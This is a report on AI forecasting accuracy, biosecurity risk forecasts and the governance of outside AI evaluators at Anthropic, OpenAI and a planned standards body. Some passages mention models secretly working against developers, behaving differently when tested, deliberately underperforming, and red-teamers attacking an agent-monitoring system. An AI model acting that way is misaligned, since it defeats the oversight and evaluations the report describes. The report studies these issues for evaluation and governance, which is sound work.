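LEAP selects its members, while Metaculus is open to anyone who wants to build a forecasting record. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Luck affects who comes first among hundreds of entrants, but three places in the top five are harder to explain by luck. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. By August he had changed his mind, though he also works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

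By contrast, professional forecasters have beaten bots in Metaculus's quarterly contests. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, their lead grew from 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 to 20 in the second quarter of 2025, and they were still ahead of individual bots on a later leaderboard. The professionals may be stronger opponents than the typical entrant in an open cup, and AI systems have improved a lot since mid-2025.

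FRI's ForecastBench compares forecasts by AI systems with those of superforecasters and the public. Its questions cover only events whose outcomes are still unknown. As Epoch AI points out, this rules out contamination, in which answers reach a model through its training data or web searches. Testing on past events is quicker but carries that risk. ForecastBench generates "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics and stock prices, and takes "market" questions from sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events.

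In October 2025, superforecasters were still more accurate than every model. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. In July 2026, FRI announced that systems from the start-up Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

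ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to a scale on which always guessing 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Harford's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟* reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special preparation.

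"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, which is a weaker claim than "equal" and easier to meet when the data are noisy. The human forecasts also date from 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how superforecasters would do on current questions. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says that this estimate becomes less reliable over time and announces a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

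Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which do better. The company has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its criticism seems fair for any claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters at their best.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction-market prices. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens might cost 70 cents, which implies a chance of about 70%. ForecastBench shows forecasters this price, and in an earlier round GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. A program that repeats the price would get the market's score without any forecasting skill.

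*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's 527 forecasters with a program that copies the market price. On market questions, 442 of them did worse than the price they had seen, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore mean little more than staying close to the market. This matters for forecasts of AI risk, many of which have no market price to copy.

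### A forecast tied to a test: AI and biological risk

From December 2024 to February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic, whether accidental or deliberate, would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability and that governments and companies had taken certain precautions. The table shows the median expert's answers, from FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

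| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on a set test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protections against jailbreaks, a requirement that frontier models stay proprietary, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA and similar material screen customers and orders. The right comparison for the 0.4% is 1.25%, not 1.5%, because the experts considered the safeguards only in the influenza scenarios. By their estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

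The test was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions on practical laboratory problems. The nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed it with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

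FRI and SecureBio found that o3 had met the condition by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. Most of the forecasters had expected this to happen after 2030. SecureBio was already testing models for this ability during the survey, according to a TIME article on the site Wish Pittsburgh.

FRI's method gives evaluators a way to say in advance what a test result would mean. Let *c* be the chance that AI meets the condition, and *r* the yearly risk if it doesn't. Someone who held both of the median views would have to accept that

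0.3% = *c* × 1.5% + (1 − *c*) × *r*.

Since *r* can't be negative, *c* can't be more than 20%, which fits the experts' belief that the result was years away. Once o3 met the condition, this person should have raised their estimate from 0.3% to about 1.5%. Evaluators can also use the answers to choose which tests to run, since a result that wouldn't change anyone's estimate is of little use.

The exact figures deserve less weight. The median risk estimate was slightly lower for AI that enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus than for AI that does well on a written test, even though the first sounds more dangerous. Only about 3% of the experts FRI invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the danger.

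A later paper by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compares forecasts with the results of a more realistic test. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use language models. Beforehand, FRI asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. The median forecasts were 12% for the group with the internet alone and 27% for the group with language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

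The difference is about one person, so the trial is compatible with a small benefit from language models, but probably not with a gain as large as the forecasters expected. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. Forecasters thus seem to have overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory, after underestimating its test scores in a different survey.

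Before the trial's results, the 77 forecasters put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, under a slightly broader definition that included $1 trillion in damage. By then o3 had met the VCT condition, so the 2025 answers implied a risk nearer 1.5%. The two groups may have included different people, which could explain the gap. People may also say a test result would alarm them more than it does when it arrives.

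The trial's results changed the forecasts only modestly. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median estimate was 0.7% for a scenario in which a later trial found a success rate of 25% with language models and 5% without.

Researchers can also estimate such risks by modeling an attack. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert judgment. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist could rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The higher figure assumes, among other things, that AI increases the share of science and engineering students able to make a virus such as influenza by ten percentage points. Both methods imply that capable AI could make such epidemics five or six times as likely, but their agreement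 is weaker evidence than it looks because both rely on experts' guesses.

### The limits of forecasting catastrophes

Nobody can score forecasts of rare catastrophes soon enough to learn who is good at making them. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. Ten years without an epidemic would have a 97% chance under the lower estimate and an 86% chance under the higher one, so such a decade would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. The record would have to stay free of epidemics for about 250 years to be 20 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one.

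AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful. One reply is to give more weight to people who do well on questions whose answers are known sooner. Parry and colleagues tried this with the 15 forecasters who had best predicted the results of the laboratory trial. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. But the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, so choosing forecasters by how well they predicted the trial did little to settle the size of the risk.

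In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began asking leading AI models for such forecasts too. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median of four models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050, compared with 2% for LEAP's experts. FRI takes the models seriously mainly because of their performance on ForecastBench, which tests accuracy over weeks or months on fairly common events. That accuracy may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away. The models' estimates also differed, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

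Conditional forecasts are even harder to score, because nobody can check them unless the condition occurs. LEAP's median expert predicts that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI will reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly and $46 billion if it progresses slowly. At most one of these scenarios can happen, so the predicted 52% gap can't be tested directly.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not reveal a cause. As Alexander explains, an election result and a recession can go together because an earlier economic problem caused both. In the biological study, a model matching virologists early would also be a sign that AI was advancing quickly in general. Part of the jump to 1.5% may therefore reflect other abilities, and a filter on virology questions wouldn't remove that part. FRI is studying how well AI systems separate causes from coincidences by having them forecast the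 strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

Small changes in wording can change what an answer means. LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average expert's answer was 23%. FRI first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" may think there is almost no chance that most of the panel will. FRI corrected its report after readers pointed out the mistake.

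Finally, panelists who share sources tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps little. If the errors of any two of 300 panelists have a correlation of 0.3, the typical error of their average is still 55% as large as that of a single forecast. Extra attempts at the same task similarly added little to the institutes' cyber tests. In LEAP's forecast for METR's time horizon, for example, many panelists may have extended the same chart. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December implies a doubling about every seven months, which is the rate METR published in 2025.

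FRI publishes analyses of panelists' written reasons along with their numbers, which helps readers see when many panelists rely on the same evidence. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly asks analysts to explain where their uncertainty comes from instead of giving only a probability. A government that has to decide on a safeguard this year can't wait for forecasts to be scored for accuracy. But if it knows that an estimate of 1.5% rests mainly on a written virology test, it can pay for another laboratory trial with newer models before relying on it.

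## Outside evaluators, auditor rules and a planned standards body

Most evidence about the risks of frontier models comes from the companies that build them. Outside reviewers such as METR usually saw what the company chose to show them, for a few weeks at a time. In September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists with lasting access close to an employee's.

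### What Anthropic promised and what METR received

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the plan on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI companies should slow down and committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators without waiting for its competitors. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could speak directly to employees and publish without editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings merely because they were unfavourable. Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that his company would also give evaluators employee-level access,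 according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

An evaluator who tests only the finished model can't see how the company trained it or which warnings its staff discussed. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, Anthropic corrected an important claim about training only after METR asked for details. An embedded evaluator could look up such details instead of guessing what to ask.

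On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may say what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal. But readers of a heavily redacted report, such as METR's October assessment of AI-assisted research, still can't check the missing evidence.

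METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. That condition has a reasonable purpose, since a report on biological weapons could help someone build one. But it means that if SecureBio publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found a problem.

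### Accenture and the problem of payment

On 18 September, the consulting company Accenture became the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing safeguards and trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. The arrangement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can also evaluate other developers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

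Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it says that the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Being a valuable customer gives Accenture some bargaining power, but if its findings led Anthropic to withdraw a model, its own staff might lose a tool they rely on.

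On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on conflicts of interest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own, govern or have other significant business with an evaluator, and the evaluator should accept no payment that depends on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business.

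The letter's conditions allow a fixed fee, but a fixed fee can still create pressure. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report would lower the chance of a renewed contract from 90% to 60%. The report would then cost the evaluator an average of $3 million, even though the fee doesn't depend on the findings. If the evaluator also has $100 million of other business with the developer and would lose an average of 5% of it because of the report, the expected cost rises to $8 million. In this example, banning other business would therefore remove more of the pressure than banning fees.

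METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, a policy that would also rule out payment for its review of the Hugging Face attack. It planned to fund its own embedded work at Anthropic. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Those ties are a reason to have evaluators with different backgrounds and donors, but they don't show that any METR finding is wrong, and METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reports.

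An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the developer for access. METR has no fee to lose, but it couldn't do its embedded work if Anthropic withdrew the laptops and badges, so it has a reason to avoid a quarrel. A contract that fixes the length of access in advance would reduce this pressure. A pooled fund would address the dependence on fees. Developers would pay into it regardless of what the evaluators found, and an independent board would decide which evaluators to hire. If contributions were voluntary, though, the largest contributors could still threaten to leave.

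### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

OpenAI's promise came into doubt around the beginning of October, when the company dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two outside organisations that examined the attack.

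OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted by Financial Express, it said it had also found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three described in their open letter. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, the company accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

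The former employees call these reasons a pretext. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property. In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, allow open discussion with them, and preserve people's ability to monitor what models do. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations.

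Both accounts involve contact with outside safety organisations, but they differ on whether the three broke the rules and whether that was the real reason. OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would settle this, perhaps for legitimate privacy reasons. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the effect on other employees matters for embedded evaluation. Staff who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, so the company needs to say clearly which conversations it permits.

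Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but the relationship continued. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported on three weeks they had spent attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to METR, they found several new weaknesses. In November, OpenAI signed another agreement with METR.

### What OpenAI signed in November

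On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September agreement in which six companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. He thinks OpenAI chose good partners but hasn't given them the access Altman described.

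Apollo's pilot has the most detailed public terms. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for secretly working against their developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims could form part of a safety case, and OpenAI describes the assessments as a complement to its safety cases for training. Each requires different evidence. For the first, Apollo needs training data and records of which answers earned rewards. For the third, it needs records of how employees used the models. A good test result would support the second claim but not the third, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

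OpenAI limits the work to agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company may withhold information because of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, but not just because it is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't assess. It can't publish information from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

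METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run, query saved versions of the model and read monitoring records. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI of over $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence.

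| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams | Anthropic can't block it and can redact only narrow categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Evidence about four claims, approved staff | Two reports, with confidential evidence redacted |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run at first | Findings after confidential information is redacted |
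| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Mostly internal, with some published findings |

Critics mainly object that the assessors don't have employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to withdraw quietly.

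Assessors who can interview only people on an approved list may miss a problem even if they hold many interviews. Suppose 200 employees work on a model and ten of them know about a serious fault. If the assessors interview 20 of the 200 at random, they have about a 66% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If the company's list happens to exclude all ten, the chance is zero. OpenAI lets assessors propose other employees, which helps if they know whom to ask for, and reading Slack would make it easier to find that out.

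OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Narrow access also protects staff privacy and trade secrets, and assessors with four months may learn more by investigating a few claims thoroughly than by reading everything. METR and Redwood had a narrow assignment when they spent weeks attacking OpenAI's monitors, and they produced important findings. But a narrow assignment can't reveal a problem in an area that neither side thought to include.

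### AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluation

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has tried to set common conditions for such work. Its AEF-1 standard covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. Readers need information about all three, because an evaluator with no financial ties may still have seen too little to support its conclusion, or may have had excellent access but be unable to publish what it found.

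A standard for the conditions of an evaluation doesn't establish that the tests are good. An evaluator could meet high standards of independence and still use a benchmark in which a third of the questions are broken. Such a standard also doesn't settle how much an evaluator embedded in the company should see. When Anthropic chose Accenture, it acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report.

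METR's *Frontier Risk Report* gives an example of useful disclosure. The four participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement takes little effort to write, and readers learn more from it than from a general assurance that the evaluator was independent.

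### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint organisation, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Their talks began before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-wide body in July 2026. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

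The model for the planned standards body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, so they can't escape a costly rule by resigning. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves its rules.

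The AI companies' plan lacks this government backing. Hassabis had wanted the US government to back the organisation, but the three companies decided to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Unless a law requires membership, a developer could leave whenever a rule might delay a profitable model. The companies might still value membership if customers, insurers or courts came to expect it.

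According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), the authority would mainly set practical benchmarks for the three companies' public safety promises and help developers test advanced models before release. The companies were also considering whether it should assess models itself. They want their own body partly because some in the industry doubt that CAISI has enough money and expertise to examine increasingly complex models.

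Such a body could also collect incident reports. After Irregular's faulty test environments affected four developers, the companies disclosed the incidents separately, up to seven weeks apart. A shared reporting system could have brought the cases together sooner and shown which evaluators used the same supplier.

The authority could also usefully accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Suppose each of four competent auditors has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, independently of the others. A developer that could hire all four and publicise only the best result would have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of getting at least one clean report. If the authority assigned a single auditor and published the result, the chance would be 20%. Accreditation alone wouldn't be enough, because a developer could still choose the most lenient accredited auditor.

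Meta opposes industry-wide coordination. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. One argument for this position is that the three founders would write rules suited to their own models and methods. But a company's failures can harm people who never chose to use its products, as happened to Hugging Face. Meta has signed the White House Accord, so it has accepted some outside assessment in principle.

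Developers of open models have a particular reason to worry about exclusion, because they cannot monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. A standard that required monitoring would exclude even harmless open models. A standard that set a limit on risk and let developers choose how to meet it would be fairer, although a very dangerous open model would probably still fail because nobody could recall it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who welcomed embedded evaluators, has cautioned more generally against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

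As of late September, the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it, and had also contacted Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The reports did not mention an appointment. Amodei wants the US government to exempt an agreement to slow development from competition law. Cooperation on tests and incident reports probably requires less legal protection than such an agreement.

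### Laws and codes on outside testing

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the most detailed official guidance on outside testing. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

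For the most capable models, the code asks developers for evaluations that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. A test is internally valid if its result reflects the model and not, for example, a broken grader. It is externally valid if the result carries over to the situations the developer cares about. The router fault in Zero Energy reduced that test's external validity.

The code also generally requires independent outside evaluators, except for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The reference model must normally have been through a full risk assessment, and the developer must know enough about how it was built and protected. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and must have no other known differences that would increase the risk.

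This exception saves evaluators from repeating a full assessment after every minor update. It is mostly useful when a developer compares a new model with its own earlier ones, because few companies know enough about a competitor's model. A developer that relies on it should also use tests that the reference model often fails, because a saturated benchmark could hide a large gain in capability.

US states have concentrated on disclosure. The Decoder lists Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. Amodei argued in June 2026 that transparency was no longer enough. He called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other dangers. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw models that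 posed unacceptable risks, much as American aviation authorities can ground an aircraft.

Two Californian bills introduced in 2025 concern organisations that check AI systems. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 instead proposed requiring AI auditors to register with a state agency from 2027. Registration lets the public see who works as an auditor and report misconduct, but it doesn't show that an auditor can tell when a model is cheating on a test.

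California can also sue developers without a special law on auditors. ITPro reports that the state sued OpenAI in November, citing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. As with tests by rivals, developers might not invite evaluators unless the law required it, for fear of creating evidence for such lawsuits.

### Company-paid, industry-run and government testing

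Developers can pay for outside tests themselves, run them through a common body or leave them to governments. Each arrangement has different strengths.

| | Independence | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-paid | Weak if the company chooses the evaluator and can end the contract | Can hire specialists quickly | Potentially very deep, but on the company's terms |
| Industry-run | Better if fees are pooled, but members may write lenient rules | Can draw on developers' experts | Depends on what members agree to share |
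| Government | No sales to protect, but open to political pressure | Varies between institutes | Voluntary unless a law compels it |

Company-paid testing can start immediately, which is an advantage when new models appear every few months. Its independence depends on contract terms, such as who can end the contract and who controls publication. A fixed term and a right to publish would protect an evaluator's work more than a general promise of independence.

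A shortage of skilled evaluators is a problem for all three arrangements. METR now works inside Anthropic, has agreements with OpenAI and has examined Google's and Meta's internal models, so it can recognise patterns across companies that no single developer would see. But if METR has a blind spot, all four companies may share it, just as several developers shared the fault in Irregular's environments. Accenture and Anthropic's planned investment could increase the number of evaluators, but training them would take time.

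Governments have no model to sell, and they can use secret information about attackers. AISI has built some of the hardest cyber tests and disclosed serious failures of its own, so government evaluators don't necessarily lack skill. Political interests can still interfere, as when American officials delayed publishing CAISI's results on DeepSeek-R1 for months. An institute with secure funding and a duty to publish would be less vulnerable to such delays.

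A government could also pay outside specialists to do the testing and require developers to give them access. This would deal with both the fees and the threat of losing access, without requiring the state to employ every expert it needs. The officials who chose the evaluators would need enough technical knowledge to recognise good work, and enough independence to renew the contract of an evaluator whose findings embarrassed an important national company.

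## When one party can rely on another's result

A government that pays specialists to test a model still has to decide how far to trust their results. Developers face the same decision when they adopt a benchmark, and so do forecasters when they extend METR's chart. The table compares ten cases in which one party relied on another's tool or result, and gives a main failure from each.

| Case | What was shared | Who checked it | What failed | Who noticed |
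|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect and Inspect Evals | Test software and ready-made tests | Maintainers and volunteers | Badly configured tools, undetected cheating | Users, including staff at AISI and CAISI |
| Joint government tests of agents | Tasks, translations and grading | The participating institutes | Faulty virtual machines, lenient model graders | The institutes, from transcripts |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange | Each company's alignment tests | Both companies, before publication | Grader errors, a scaffold that suited one side | The companies that ran the tests |
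| SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath | Tasks and answer keys | Experts, before release | Correct answers marked wrong | OpenAI and Epoch AI, 18 to 19 months later |
| METR's time horizon | A measurement | METR and outside analysts | An error in fitting the curve, too few long tasks | Mostly METR |
| Irregular's cyber tests | Test environments | Nobody effectively, before July 2026 | An open internet connection | Anthropic, about six months after the first known incident |
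| AISI's safety case template | An argument | Other safety researchers | No argument linking monitoring to the claim about novel attacks | Safety engineers |
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | A judgment of risk | An internal team and METR | A wrong answer about training | Anthropic, after METR asked for details |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's panels | Probabilities | Later events | Forecasts of AI test scores that were too low | The institute, when results arrived |
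| Embedded evaluators | Findings from inside a company | No common body yet | Limits on whom OpenAI's assessors can interview | Outside researchers |

A user or an outsider exposed the fault in half of the cases. Checks before release missed most of the faults. Those who found faults usually had more information than a score, such as transcripts, logs or the chance to ask questions. The table includes only failures that somebody found and disclosed, so shared tools probably fail more often than the table shows.

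### What the relying party has to know

Anyone who relies on a result first needs to know exactly what it covers. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose that outside evaluators state the boundary of each evaluation. They would list the system's version, permitted uses, users, connected tools and data, and active safeguards, along with anything they left out. The finding would apply only within that boundary, so a result for a model used to draft emails wouldn't carry over to the same model used to screen job applicants.

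The test also has to be valid for the claim. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a model's failure at a practice task rules out a dangerous ability only if the ability requires success at that task. A model that can't solve a hacking puzzle might still get into a company by tricking an employee into giving up a password. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to rule out such routes for human attackers, whose methods experts can study. They see no way yet to do so for an AI system acting on its own, which might find routes that people wouldn't think of.

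Even a change in question format can hide a gain in ability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's report on o3 used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version that requires picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that this ability had stopped improving. The question sets also differed slightly, so the format may not explain the whole change.

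Evaluators have to show that they tried hard enough to elicit the ability. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators an advantage over real attackers. Evaluators could fine-tune a version of the model that has had no safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. If the evaluators still fail, attackers probably will too. This comparison doesn't help with a model that acts on its own, because evaluators then have to get close to the limit of what the model can do, and it may be underperforming on purpose.

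The relying party also needs enough detail to repeat the test, or at least to audit the logs. Taking part in a test doesn't guarantee access to that detail. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles of all ten members of the governments' network in its three published joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from annotating data to designing tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model.

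An evaluator can be independent of the developer and still depend on whoever supplies its computing power, funding or access to models. Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that groups that designed their own tests but didn't control these resources were at most partly independent. This is partly true by definition, since Adan and colleagues count evaluators as fully independent only if they can continue without a supplier's approval. But the dependence matters in practice, because an evaluator that loses access can't repeat its test when someone questions the result.

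Every result also needs an expiry date. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to reassess a system whenever its developer updates the model or changes the technology around it. An old result can mislead even if the model stays the same, because attackers build better scaffolds. The expiry date is hardest to set when evaluators look for early signs of a dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can predict how much more training will take a model from the early sign to the dangerous ability, or be sure that the sign will appear first.

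### How much a negative result is worth

Let *π* be the probability, before testing, that a model has a dangerous capability. Suppose a test detects the capability with probability *s* if the model has it, and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to

*π*(1 − *s*) / [*π*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *π*)].

If *π* = 10%, 100 out of 1,000 such models have the capability. A test that detects it 90% of the time misses 10 of them and correctly clears the 900 models without it. Of the 910 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, or 1.1%. A test that detects the capability only half the time misses 50, so 50 of the 950 models that pass are dangerous, or 5.3%.

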